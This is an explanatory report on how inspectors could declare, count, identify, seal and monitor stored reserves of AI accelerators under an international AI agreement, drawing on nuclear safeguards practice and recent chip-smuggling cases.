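# Inspecting and Counting Sealed Reserves of AI Chips

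## What a sealed compute reserve is and what an inspection should show

A sealed compute reserve is a declared stock of AI chips that its owner keeps but has agreed not to use. The chips sit in closed containers under seals, and outside inspectors return over the years to check that nobody has opened the containers or taken anything away. If the agreement lapses, or its parties loosen it, the owner can plug the chips back in.

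The idea comes from a wider debate about how states could verify a limit on AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls verification practical because frontier AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Inspectors can count chips and lock them up, but they can't do this with algorithms. No treaty appears to provide for a sealed reserve of chips, and no published proposal appears to set out the whole procedure. Most of the method therefore has to be drawn from the nearest existing practice, inspections of nuclear material, chemical weapons and conventional arms, and the rest has to be inferred.

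Much of the vocabulary comes from them too. The host is the state or company whose reserve is inspected. The inspectorate is the body that inspects it, which is an international agency in some proposals and the rival state's own auditors in others. The host starts with a declaration, a statement of what it holds and where. The inspectorate checks the declaration in the baseline count, a first full count, and then closes each container with a tamper-indicating seal, a uniquely identifiable device that shows whether someone has opened the container. The seal saves inspectors from starting over at each later visit, but it does not keep anyone out. As long as seals, cameras and visits form an unbroken record, inspectors have continuity of knowledge, meaning they can rely on what they have already checked. They are looking for diversion, the secret removal of chips from the reserve.

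### The chips and their common unit

An accelerator is a chip specialised for training and running AI models, which mostly means multiplying very large tables of numbers. The standard example is Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives its price as $40,000, while Scher and colleagues put sixteen of them at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. At those prices, a store of 10,000 H100s would be worth $300 million to $400 million. The count leaves out phones and laptops. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues that hundreds of small chips used in place of an H100 would perform far worse than their combined specifications suggest, because of delays between the chips and problems with memory.

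Large users buy accelerators in servers and racks, from several makers. *Article II*, the definitions article of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of the clusters it would cover. They include three H100 servers of eight chips each in one building, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and a pod of 32 of Google's TPUv6e chips. These chips differ a good deal in computing power, so counting them can mislead. The H100-equivalent is a unit that expresses any chip's computing power as a number of H100s. Scher and colleagues use it to set their limit, under which nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Three eight-chip H100 servers would exceed that limit, since they total 24 H100-equivalents.

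Suppose a host declares 10,000 H100s and 4,000 newer chips, each counted as 2.5 H100s under the agreement. The reserve holds 14,000 chips, or 20,000 H100-equivalents. If 400 of the newer chips go missing, the reserve loses under 3 per cent of its chips but 5 per cent of its computing power. The declaration therefore has to list chips by model. The agreement also has to fix the conversion rate in advance, since a newer chip's advantage over an H100 may differ between arithmetic and memory.

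### Sealed chips and "strategic compute"

American policy proposals of 2026 use similar words for nearly the opposite of a sealed reserve. In a letter of 26 May, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged the party leaders in Congress to remedy a shortage of "strategic compute". Lehane defines this as a dedicated, ready supply of chips, together with the data centres, energy and technical operators needed to run advanced models. His example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers were able to run OpenAI's o3 model on it for national security work because the machine was already there.

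In August, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), an American policy organisation, called for a more military reserve, a "Strategic Compute Reserve" under the Department of War. It based its case on wartime demand. In the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran, US forces used a targeting system called Maven, and classified workloads rose by 89 per cent month on month. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was preparing further steps to ease the compute bottleneck. Earlier, NSTC's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint, had proposed computing capacity that the country could call on in a crisis.

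All of these call for machines that the government can use at short notice. A sealed reserve reassures the other party only while every chip stays off, and it brings foreign inspectors into the building, so the same chips cannot serve both purposes. Lehane likens strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, while acknowledging differences. The comparison fits sealed chips better in one respect, because stored oil is also idle, but the United States can draw on its oil without breaking a promise to anyone.

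### Idle chips in published proposals

Most proposals for AI agreements assume that the chips keep running while they are monitored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay there. According to the paper, states could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws on more than fifty years of nuclear inspections, and one appendix sketches how inspectors might verify a state's accounts of its AI chips. The sketch covers attempts to move chips to undeclared sites or tamper with them at known ones. Baker calls it hypothetical and says it is not a policy suggestion.

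If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, from the same draft treaty as the list of clusters above, has the clearest provision for chips that do not run at all. The treaty's inspectorate, the ISIA, may check running chips by posting inspectors on site, installing cameras, measuring power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning declared work at its own facility to see whether the declaration was true. If the ISIA judges that these methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must power the chips off, and inspectors or another approved mechanism must continually verify that they stay off. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V* makes such a check possible by gathering chips into declared facilities.

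The clause mentions neither seals nor storage. Applying it to sealed chips is therefore an inference, though a short one, since an "approved mechanism" could well be a seal. A chip that is only switched off may still sit in its rack, ready to be switched back on, so a person or device has to keep watching it. A sealed chip needs less watching, but someone first has to unplug it, pack it and close the container.

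*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, also seems to leave room for idle chips. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan mainly keeps chips in use. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the United States and China move nearly all their chips into licensed data centres and send auditors into each other's. But a footnote in Forethought's critique, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, says countries also hold some compute in "cold storage", in the same shares as before the deal: 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else. The footnote is evidence that someone planning an AI agreement saw a use for idle chips, but it doesn't mention seals or inspectors, or explain how anyone would check the chips.

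### Why a party would keep chips it may not run

One reason to keep chips in a reserve is that they are scarce. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reported in May that chip production was becoming the tightest limit on companies seeking more compute, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A state that gave up its chips could not quickly replace them if an agreement failed.

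A sealed reserve also affects the balance of power if the agreement collapses. In Plan A, each side could then destroy the other's newer data centres, but the chips in cold storage would survive. The plan gives the United States 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent by 2040, a ratio of a little under two to one. Forethought calculates that with only the stored chips left, the ratio would be ten to one. A reserve therefore preserves the balance from when the parties sealed it, which is a good reason for only the leader to want one.

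Under Article VII, chips are turned off for the more modest reason that inspectors cannot yet tell what they are being used for. The same article commits the agency to developing better monitoring, so an owner who expects that work to succeed has good reason to keep the hardware.

A sealed reserve also has a drawback. Forethought's main objection to Plan A is that it accumulates computing power that a breakdown would release all at once. Forethought cites the planners' own estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway, AI-driven burst of AI research about five times as fast. A reserve of old chips adds much less compute than a decade of new building would, but the host can bring it back into use faster than anyone can manufacture the same amount.

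Governments had not agreed to such inspections by the summer of 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recorded in late July 2026, treats mutual inspection of American and Chinese chips as something still to negotiate. The team behind Plan A puts the chance of it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate on it internationally, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. This support falls some way short of consent to foreign inspectors in a storeroom. The methods are more likely to be tried first in export control.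 IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that checks on exported chips would test mechanisms that a broader AI agreement could later use.

### Four claims in one storeroom

A host that shows inspectors a full storeroom is asking them to accept four claims. Nuclear practice already separates the last from the other three. The distinctions among the first three are inferred from the ways a host could cheat.

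| Claim | What would make it false | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The declared number of chips is present | Missing chips, empty or half-filled containers | A count, set against the declaration |
| These are the same chips, and they work | Dead boards, older models or copies in place of the originals | Serial numbers and other identifiers, tests on a sample |
| Nobody has used them since the last check | Chips that someone took out, ran and put back, or ran inside the store | Unbroken seals, camera records, no power or network connection |
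| The host has no other chips hidden elsewhere | An undeclared data centre or warehouse | Supply-chain records, intelligence, whistleblowers, short-notice visits to suspect sites |

The first claim can hold while the third fails, because a count covers a single moment and non-use has to last for months. Suppose the host removes 1,000 chips the day after a visit, runs them for two months and returns them the day before the next one. The total and every serial number would match, and only a broken seal or a camera record would reveal the removal. Seals only preserve the findings of the baseline count, so the reverse problem arises if nobody looks inside a container before closing it. An intact seal would then show that the contents have not changed, but not what they are.

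The second claim is awkward because it has two parts. A serial number may identify a chip, but it does not show that the chip works, so a host could declare burnt-out boards and keep the good ones for itself. Checking that a chip works requires powering it up, which suspends for an hour the condition that the seal protects. A chip may also fail in storage through nobody's fault.

A sealed reserve has an advantage over a working data centre on the third claim. Article VII has to separate permitted work from forbidden work, so it allows limits on the speed of the chips, the links between them and the precision of their arithmetic. All work is forbidden in a sealed reserve, so inspectors do not need to know what any program does and have no reason to see the owner's data or software. Baker treats the exposure of such data and software to spies as the first objection that chip users would raise.

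Even the best seals and the most careful count cannot test the fourth claim, because every seal in the declared reserve could be intact while other chips remain untracked. Astral Codex Ten reports the Plan A team's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. For a country with a million H100-equivalents, the remainder would be 15,000, more than 900 times what Scher and colleagues would tolerate in one unmonitored place.

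Baker recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency's older safeguards concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system, but it has faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating.

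Even an honest host may be unable to account for all the chips on its territory. Kokotajlo points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that, because of smuggling, the Chinese government might not know where some of the chips in China are. It could truthfully say that it had no secret project, and the Americans would have no reason to believe it.

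## Declaring the reserve and making the first full count

The declaration only has to list what the host is putting into the reserve, so a host can complete it accurately even if it has lost track of smuggled chips. Inspectors can check each line against a physical object.

### What the host writes down

The nearest published model is Baker's hypothetical treaty on AI chips. Each state would give an international organisation a list of its cutting-edge chips, with each chip's location, specifications and unique identifier, and would keep the list up to date. States could keep the chips only in factories, data centres, storage facilities and destruction sites, or in transit between these for a limited time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, countries also keep a registry of chip owners and locations, and inspectors look for a random sample of the chips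 they expect to find.

Neither proposal goes down to the level of a container. For a sealed reserve, the obvious extension is a list with one line per chip, giving its site, building, room, container, position in the container, model, serial number and condition. Inspectors then know which serial number belongs in each slot before anyone opens a container. The last column gives the chip's computing power in H100-equivalents. The host should copy this figure from the agreement's conversion table, since a host that rated its own chips could inflate their ratings.

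The list also needs a date and an hour, because inspectors can't count a store whose contents are still moving. Otherwise, a host could move the same fifty containers from a room inspectors have counted to one they haven't. Baker suggests posting inspectors at the exits to check anything that leaves a room before that room is counted. Baker also suggests a minimum stay for chips that arrive at a storage site, similar to a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Without one, the operator could always claim that it had just shipped out the chips inspectors asked to see.

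A declaration reveals some sensitive information, but states have accepted more sensitive disclosures, as Baker points out. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. Serial numbers are less sensitive, but they can show who bought what and when.

A host that objects to handing over all the serial numbers could use a cryptographic commitment, one of the tools that *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) surveys. For each container, the host would run the serial numbers and a random number through a one-way function, which turns them into a short string, and give inspectors only the string. Without the random number, an outsider could guess serial numbers until the function produced the same string. The host would then reveal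 the serial numbers and random number only for the containers that inspectors choose, and inspectors would run the same function to check that the result matches the string they already hold. This prevents the host from changing its list to suit what inspectors find.

### Choosing what to count

The agreement has to define what counts as one item. For example, a reserve of 72,000 accelerators might be stored in 1,000 containers, each with one rack built like Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Each rack has 18 trays of accelerators, with two boards per tray and two accelerators per board.

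| Unit | Number to count | Work for inspectors | What a host could still conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed container | 1,000 | Read a number on the outside | Anything, including an empty container |
| 72-chip rack | 1,000 | Open the container and look in | Empty trays behind real front panels |
| Server tray | 18,000 | Scan each tray's label | Missing boards inside a closed tray |
| Board | 36,000 | Slide out and open each tray | Dead or weaker chips under the cooling plates |
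| Chip | 72,000 | Take off the cooling plate, or power the chip up and query it | Copied identities |

Even the smallest unit, the chip, needs a definition. Some accelerators join two pieces of silicon in one package, so honest counts by the host and the inspectorate could differ by a factor of two. Counting trays can also cause errors, because this kind of rack includes nine trays that hold network switches and no accelerators.

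The effort grows quickly towards the bottom of the table. Suppose a two-person team needs half an hour to open a container and scan its 18 trays, and ten more minutes for each tray it opens. Five teams would then scan the whole store in about 13 working days, and opening every tray would take them another 75. Baker roughly estimates that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year when they take full inventories at nuclear facilities. A chip-by-chip count of this one reserve would involve about half as many items, and a tray count about an eighth as many.

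The parties can use different units for different tasks. No source sets out this arrangement, but they could sensibly keep the accounts in chips, count every tray, open a random sample of trays and put the seals on containers. The accounts have to be in chips because the agreement limits computing power, which can't be worked out from the number of containers.

Harack and colleagues see the number of chips as the main remaining problem with using human inspectors. They judge it infeasible to fully inspect all of the millions of AI chips that already exist at short intervals. But they think a reasonable number of inspectors could check all the hardware in a data centre at the outset and later return to small parts of it, which suits a sealed reserve well.

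### Telling a working accelerator from an empty box

A host might try to pass off dummy servers as real ones, as American prosecutors allege one group did. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026), an indictment unsealed in March accuses three people linked to the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia-powered servers to China. The group allegedly kept thousands of empty server shells in Southeast Asia to fool inspectors, and workers allegedly used hair dryers to loosen serial-number stickers on real servers so they could move the stickers to the dummies. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* adds that the dummies came in Supermicro's own boxes, with its labels. The accounts differ on where the dummies stood, and PC Gamer's *The co-founder of a major datacenter company has been charged* reports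 the Justice Department's caution that every fact described is an allegation.

The dummies were supposedly waiting for a local customer to install them. A sealed reserve would also look like a warehouse of boxed, unused servers, so this case is a closer precedent than most from nuclear inspections. Inspectors who only compared stickers with a list would not have detected the dummies.

An inspector can defeat this trick by opening the box and sliding out a tray to see whether it contains boards, memory and cooling plates. This reveals little that the host needs to keep secret. Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that a person using only their own senses in a data centre would learn anything highly sensitive. The inspector would see the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what the inspection is meant to check. In a store, the hardware isn't even connected.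 The same report advises states to keep AI hardware away from military equipment, so that a visit to one doesn't expose the other. But a visual check can't distinguish a working chip from a burnt-out one, and cooling plates may hide the markings that separate one model from the next.

Weighing is quicker and reveals even less. Harack and colleagues write that nuclear inspectors sometimes weighed and measured an object from the outside, or looked at it under a shroud, so that its owner could keep the design secret. They add that negotiators would have to devise an equivalent for AI hardware. Inspectors could detect empty shells by weighing a container of chips, unless the host had added ballast. A dead chip weighs the same as a working one, so weighing works best as a first screen for deciding which containers to open.

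X-ray imaging shows more than a visual inspection and is less intrusive than dismantling. An image of a closed tray should show whether each board carries a large processor with memory beside it, and perhaps which model the processor is. Nvidia sells its boards commercially, so a rival state would learn little from an image that it couldn't learn by buying one. The owner of a chip designed for its own data centres would risk revealing more. X-ray images can't show whether a chip works.

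Only a powered test can show that a chip works and is the declared model. The inspectors pick trays at random, the host's staff connect them to a test bench, and each chip runs a calculation whose answer and normal running time both sides know. A dead chip returns nothing, and a weaker chip takes too long or runs out of memory. The bench must have no network connection, or a faster machine elsewhere could supply the answers. The host will want to remove any storage drives beforehand, because old data may remain on them, and it will worry about what the inspectors' software could leave behind. Both sides would therefore have to approve the bench and the program. The best time for this test is the baseline count, when the container is not yet sealed.

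A powered test cannot rule out hidden alterations to the chip. Harack and colleagues report that nobody knows a non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip, spread over dozens of layers, or to prove that two chips are identical. An analyst can photograph a layer, strip it off and photograph the next, but that destroys the chip. This limitation is a serious obstacle for agreements that rely on chips to report their own activity, but it matters much less for a reserve, where inspectors only need to know that the object is an accelerator of the declared model and that it runs.

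Paper records can help inspectors check whether the declared chips ever existed. The manufacturer can confirm that it made a chip with a given serial number, which model it was and who bought it. This reveals the host's purchases and suppliers, but it doesn't prove that the chip being inspected is the one in the records, because it may carry another chip's sticker. Records can also be false. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up server exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Inspectors should therefore get records directly from the chip designer, the factory and the server maker and compare them, so that a forger would need help in several companies.

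### Serial numbers, keys and glitter

If the prosecutors are right, a person can move a printed serial number with a hair dryer. A serial number that the chip reports electronically is harder to move, but inspectors then depend on the software that reports it.

A private key is stronger. This is a secret number inside the chip that it uses to sign messages. Inspectors send the chip a random message to sign, then check the signature against a public key that the manufacturer supplied. As Ansari describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia already fuses such a key into the H100 at the factory. Anyone who extracts the key can make another device pass for that chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers existing chips probably insecure against the most capable states, and expects better-protected chips to take at least two more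 years. Harack and colleagues also see serious open questions about on-chip keys.

How much this matters to a reserve depends on how many keys a host would have to steal. Ansari argues that a state with a specialised laboratory could probe or edit individual chips, but that doing this to thousands would be economically implausible. The greater danger is a compromise in the supply chain, which could affect a whole production run at once. Inspectors can therefore trust the keys of imported chips more than those of chips made by the host's own industry. A domestic manufacturer could keep a copy of every key and give the copies to its government.

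Researchers have also proposed physical unclonable functions, circuits that derive an identity from tiny accidental differences between chips. The chip needs no stored secret number, and in principle a factory couldn't make a second one that gave the same responses. In 2025, Harack and colleagues called these circuits potentially more tamper-resistant but included them among the techniques with unresolved security problems. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari still reports a need for more research on their security and feasibility. Ansari also mentions a proposal to record chip serial numbers on a blockchain, which would make the register hard to alter but wouldn't tie a number to a particular physical chip.

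All the electronic methods need power, and a sealed chip has none. Location checks, which measure how long a chip takes to answer distant servers, fail for the same reason. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that proposed American legislation would require location-tracking technology in advanced chips. This might help find chips outside the reserve, but it would not work on the sealed chips inside.

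For a registry that inspectors update only on rare visits, Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and a photograph as a much simpler identifier. The flakes settle in a random pattern that a forger would struggle to reproduce. An inspector could spread the glue across the edge of a board and the screws that hold its cooling plate, photograph it, and compare the pattern years later without needing electricity. Inspectors have to test the board before applying the glitter, because the pattern can only show that this is the board they saw on the first day, not where the chip came from.

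### How ready the methods are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates chip counting as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors would use unique identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present, then count them. The paper gives the same rating to a registry of chip owners and locations, but warns that the initial work may be hard because nobody appears to have kept a central record of the millions of chips already made.

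Ansari grades 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. Ansari grades physical inspection, including inspection of chip storage sites, as currently deployable, and a chip registry one step lower because it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari's main reservation about inspections is that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

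These ratings measure technical readiness, and neither work reports a trial count under an agreement. They also cover tasks of very different difficulty. Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level is meant to detect active deception, and which includes short-notice visits, checks on hardware identity and destructive tests on samples. Its developers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". So inspectors could count and open trays now, but a determined state could defeat any method they have for proving each chip's identity.

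### A ledger for 1,000 containers

Suppose the reserve of 72,000 chips contains two models, A and B, in racks that look alike. The agreement counts each A chip as 2.5 H100s and each B chip as 4. The host declares 600 containers of A and 400 of B, and admits that 40 of the chips no longer work. All the figures are invented.

Inspectors scan every tray. They also power up one tray from each of 360 containers, 1,440 chips in all, choosing only among chips that the host declared to be working. They find that container 731, declared as model B, holds 72 working model A chips, and that four other model A chips fail the test.

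| | Model A | Model B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips declared | 43,200 | 28,800 | 72,000 |
| Declared as failed | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Declared working capacity, in H100-equivalents | 107,940 | 115,136 | 223,076 |
| Correction for container 731, in chips | +72 | −72 | 0 |
| Chips present | 43,272 | 28,728 | 72,000 |
| Further failures found in the test | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Chips present and not known to have failed | 43,244 | 28,712 | 71,956 |
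| Corrected capacity, in H100-equivalents | 108,110 | 114,848 | 222,958 |

The host declared the correct number of chips and containers but overstated their total computing power by 118 H100-equivalents. Container 731 accounts for 108 of these, since each of its 72 chips is worth 1.5 less than declared, and the four failures account for the other 10.

Failed chips stay in the store and are listed in the ledger with a capacity of zero. Otherwise, the host might declare working chips failed and remove them as scrap. Inspectors should therefore also test some of the 40 declared failures. Baker's sketch would require either that inspectors be present when a state destroys chips or that the state store them until they are obsolete.

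The four new failures came from a sample of only one chip in fifty. At the same rate, the whole reserve would contain about 200 undeclared failures, though with so few cases the true number could easily be anywhere from 50 to 500. Two hundred dead chips would reduce the reserve by 500 to 800 H100-equivalents, several times the correction in the ledger. The inspectors should record this estimate beside the total without changing the total, since they don't know which chips are dead. They can then compare the failure rate with the host's maintenance records from before the chips went into storage. A much higher rate in the reserve might mean that the host had filled it with discarded boards.

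The discrepancy in container 731 may be a clerical error. The tray serial numbers match the manufacturer's records for model A, and the tray that inspectors powered up ran at model A's speed, so they know what is in the container. They still have to find out whether 72 chips of model B exist somewhere else. Suppose the host bought model B only for the reserve. If the manufacturer sold the host 28,728 of them, somebody mislabeled a rack, and a corrected declaration settles the matter. If the manufacturer sold the host 28,800, then 72 chips are missing, even though the reserve's total count was exactly right. Those 72 chips amount to 288 H100-equivalents, 18 times what Scher and colleagues would allow in one unmonitored place.

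## Sealing the chips and watching the store between visits

To rely on the corrected ledger a year later, inspectors need evidence that nobody has touched the chips since the count. Nuclear inspectors get such evidence from containment and surveillance, which means containers and rooms closed with seals, plus cameras and other sensors. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on stored AI chips, so it is an inference that they would work for a reserve.

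### Data centre or warehouse

The host can disconnect the racks and leave them in the data centre, or move them to a warehouse without the power and cooling to run them. The reserve of 72,000 chips in the baseline count fills 1,000 racks. Each rack draws about 120 kilowatts at full load, so running them all would take about 120 megawatts. An ordinary warehouse might have a power connection of a few hundred kilowatts, enough for two or three racks. The costs and times below are rough estimates.

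| | Racks left in the data centre | Racks moved to a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No move, but an expensive hall stands idle | Packing, transport and some breakages, then cheap space |
| Time to restart most of the chips | Days to weeks | Months if a suitable hall is free, a year or more if the host has to build one |
| Ease of checking | Nearby power, cooling and staff help to hide secret use | A large electrical load or a departing chip stands out |

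Leaving the sealed racks in place ties up an expensive building. At the common rule of thumb of $10 million per megawatt, a 120-megawatt hall costs about $1.2 billion without the chips. The owner would want to fill any spare space with working machines, which would make the sealed ones harder to check. Technicians would come and go every day with spare parts, and secretly switching on one sealed rack beside 1,000 working ones would raise the hall's power use by only a thousandth.

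The parties will disagree about how fast a restart should be. Storing the chips in a warehouse slows the sudden release of computing power that worries Forethought, but a reserve that takes a year to restart gives little protection to an owner who keeps chips as insurance. The delay also depends on whether the host has spare halls. If it has an empty one with 120 megawatts available, a restart takes only as long as moving and reconnecting the racks. The agreement should therefore require the host to declare its spare halls as well as its stored chips.

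If the chips stay in the data centre, the host could remove the power bars and coolant hoses behind the sealed racks and store them elsewhere. Restarting the chips would then take days of work in view of the cameras.

Storing the chips in a warehouse means moving them there. Racks of this kind weigh well over a tonne, and some boards will break on the way. Chips can also disappear in transit, so inspectors should seal the containers before the move and check every seal on arrival. Damp air in the warehouse can corrode idle boards. The host can put drying agents inside each container or run dehumidifiers for the whole building, but dehumidifiers add to the electrical load that inspectors have to account for.

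### From fitting a seal to checking it

Most seals are loops. The inspector passes a wire or an optical fibre through the fittings that hold the container shut, then joins the two ends inside a small seal body. Anyone who opens the container has to break the loop or the body. The seal carries a mark that is very hard to copy, so the host can't simply fit a new one.

The IAEA's oldest type of seal, which it has used since the 1960s, is a copper and brass device no larger than a coin. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes how inspectors use it. They thread a stranded wire around the item and through the base of the seal, then snap on a cap. The inner surfaces carry unique markings, which the IAEA records before it issues the seal. On a later visit, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. The inspector leaves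 the site without a final result because staff in Vienna still have to compare the markings with the record.

Inspectors can check a newer model, the field verifiable passive seal, on the spot. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and needs no battery or tools. When inspectors fit one, they record its location and take three reference photographs with a special reader. At the next visit, they take new photographs with the same kind of reader and compare them with the originals. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, says this seal is gradually replacing the metal one.

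The IAEA's Bulletin of June 2016 describes a fibre-optic seal called COBRA, whose cable contains many fine light-carrying cores. Closing the seal cuts some of the cores at random, so they produce a unique pattern when an inspector shines a light through the cable. A camera records the pattern for comparison at the next visit. Inspectors typically fit COBRA seals alongside metal ones to improve reliability.

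An electronic seal checks its fibre loop by sending a pulse of light through it at short intervals. It records the date, time and duration of every opening in encrypted memory. The operator can therefore open a door for declared work while inspectors are away, and the inspectors can later compare the record with the declaration. The IAEA has started to replace its older electronic model with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. Engineers finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

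Inspectors can also read some electronic seals remotely. This saves them trips to collect data, but for a chip reserve the greater benefit would be faster detection. With a passive seal, inspectors learn of an opening only at their next visit, perhaps a year later, while an electronic seal with a working link could alert them the same day. However, the inspectorate has to maintain the electronics and replace batteries, and the host has to accept a foreign transmitter in its building.

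For a container that will stay shut for many years, the weld that closes it can serve as the seal. The IAEA's laser mapping system maps the weld's surface in detail, then scans it again later to check for changes. In 2024, inspectors used the system on casks of spent nuclear fuel in Canada. A welded steel box would suit chips that nobody plans to touch, but inspectors would have to cut it open to test a sample.

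The IAEA verified 26,000 seals of all types in 2023, the latest year for which a count is available, slightly more than the 25,600 it reported for 2022. An undated IAEA overview puts the number of seals installed at more than 23,000. Two seals on each of 1,000 chip containers would total 2,000, less than a tenth of the number installed.

Inspectors could fit all of the seals themselves, because the contents of a reserve hardly change. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) deals with a much busier site, a planned Swedish repository for spent fuel. Its operators would ship sealed casks about once a day for several decades, and handling every seal would heavily burden IAEA inspectors. A chip reserve could use passive seals on the containers, which only inspectors would touch, and an electronic seal on the building's door, which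 the host's staff could open for declared maintenance.

Specialists who test seals have found that many can be defeated. They say much depends on inspection practice, above all on training inspectors to recognise the weaknesses of the particular seal they are checking. Inspectors can also replace seals on a schedule, so that the host does not have, say, ten years to study the same one. The host will be suspicious of foreign devices placed next to its chips, so inspectors could let it pick a few seals at random from each batch and take them apart before the rest are fitted.

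### The walls, hinges and floor

A seal can show only whether someone has opened its loop. Someone could remove a side panel and empty the container while leaving the seal intact. The sealed door therefore has to be the only way in, or getting in any other way has to leave obvious damage. This is why the IAEA treats a careful examination of the enclosure as part of verifying a seal.

An ordinary server rack makes a poor container. Its panels come off for maintenance, and it has openings for cables and coolant pipes, so a seal on the front door would prove very little. A standard shipping container is much sturdier, but its floor is usually wooden, and an inspector can't see the underside when the container rests on concrete.

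A purpose-built container would have six welded steel sides and one door. Its hinges would have no parts removable from the outside, and the loop would join the door directly to the frame instead of passing through a detachable handle. The container would stand on blocks so that inspectors could look underneath. A plain coat of paint would make a later cut or weld easier to see, especially if inspectors had photographed every side at the baseline count.

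Sealing the whole room could save the inspectorate hundreds of seals, but the room's walls, roof, floor and air ducts would then become part of the container, and a gap in any of them would expose every chip inside. With separate containers, inspectors can closely examine a random sample of them, and damage to one casts much less doubt on the others.

### Cameras, exits and meters

Cameras can record suspicious activity that breaks no seal, such as a person working behind a container or a lorry at a side door. The IAEA maintained 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities in 2023. It says its newer models have tamper-indicating housings to protect the electronics, three layers of cryptography to protect the images, and long-lasting batteries to keep them running if outside power fails. Inspectors can use cameras supplied by the host, as the IAEA does under joint-use arrangements with national authorities,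 but they need a way to confirm that the images are genuine.

A camera fails if something blocks its view, if the lights go out, or if nobody looks at the pictures. To speed up the review, the IAEA has authorised image-recognition software at seven facilities in Canada, and reports that this saves inspectors substantial time. A sealed store should need less review than a working nuclear plant, because on most days nobody should be in the room. Any picture with a person in it therefore deserves attention.

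Door and motion sensors record when someone enters, even in the dark, but not what the person does there. A door sensor misses anyone who comes in another way, and a motion sensor can react to animals or moving air. If false alarms become frequent, inspectors may stop taking any alarm seriously.

A laser curtain covers a larger area by detecting anything that crosses into it. The IAEA had installed such systems at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024, and it calls them an efficient alternative to sealing casks one by one. One curtain could cover hundreds of chip containers, but a single unexplained crossing would cast doubt on all of them. If each container also had a seal, inspectors could check the seals instead of recounting all the chips.

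Exit checks are meant to catch chips being taken out of the store, but weighing a lorry is too crude. A typical truck scale reads in steps of 20 kilograms, and an H100 on a plug-in card weighs a little over one kilogram. Sixteen of these cards, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in one unmonitored place, would weigh less than a single step. Inspectors would do better to weigh trolleys and X-ray bags and boxes, which is practical in a warehouse that almost nothing should leave. Exit checks fail if the host has an exit that inspectors don't know about, and they cannot detect the use of chips inside the store.

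Power meters can detect use of the sealed chips. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest estimating how much computing a data centre does from the energy it receives, but they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. A warehouse of sealed chips is easier to monitor because no computing is allowed there. Suppose the lights, cameras and dehumidifiers use 20 kilowatts. Switching on one 72-chip rack would multiply the building's consumption by seven, and even a single server with eight H100s, at about 10 kilowatts, would raise it by half.

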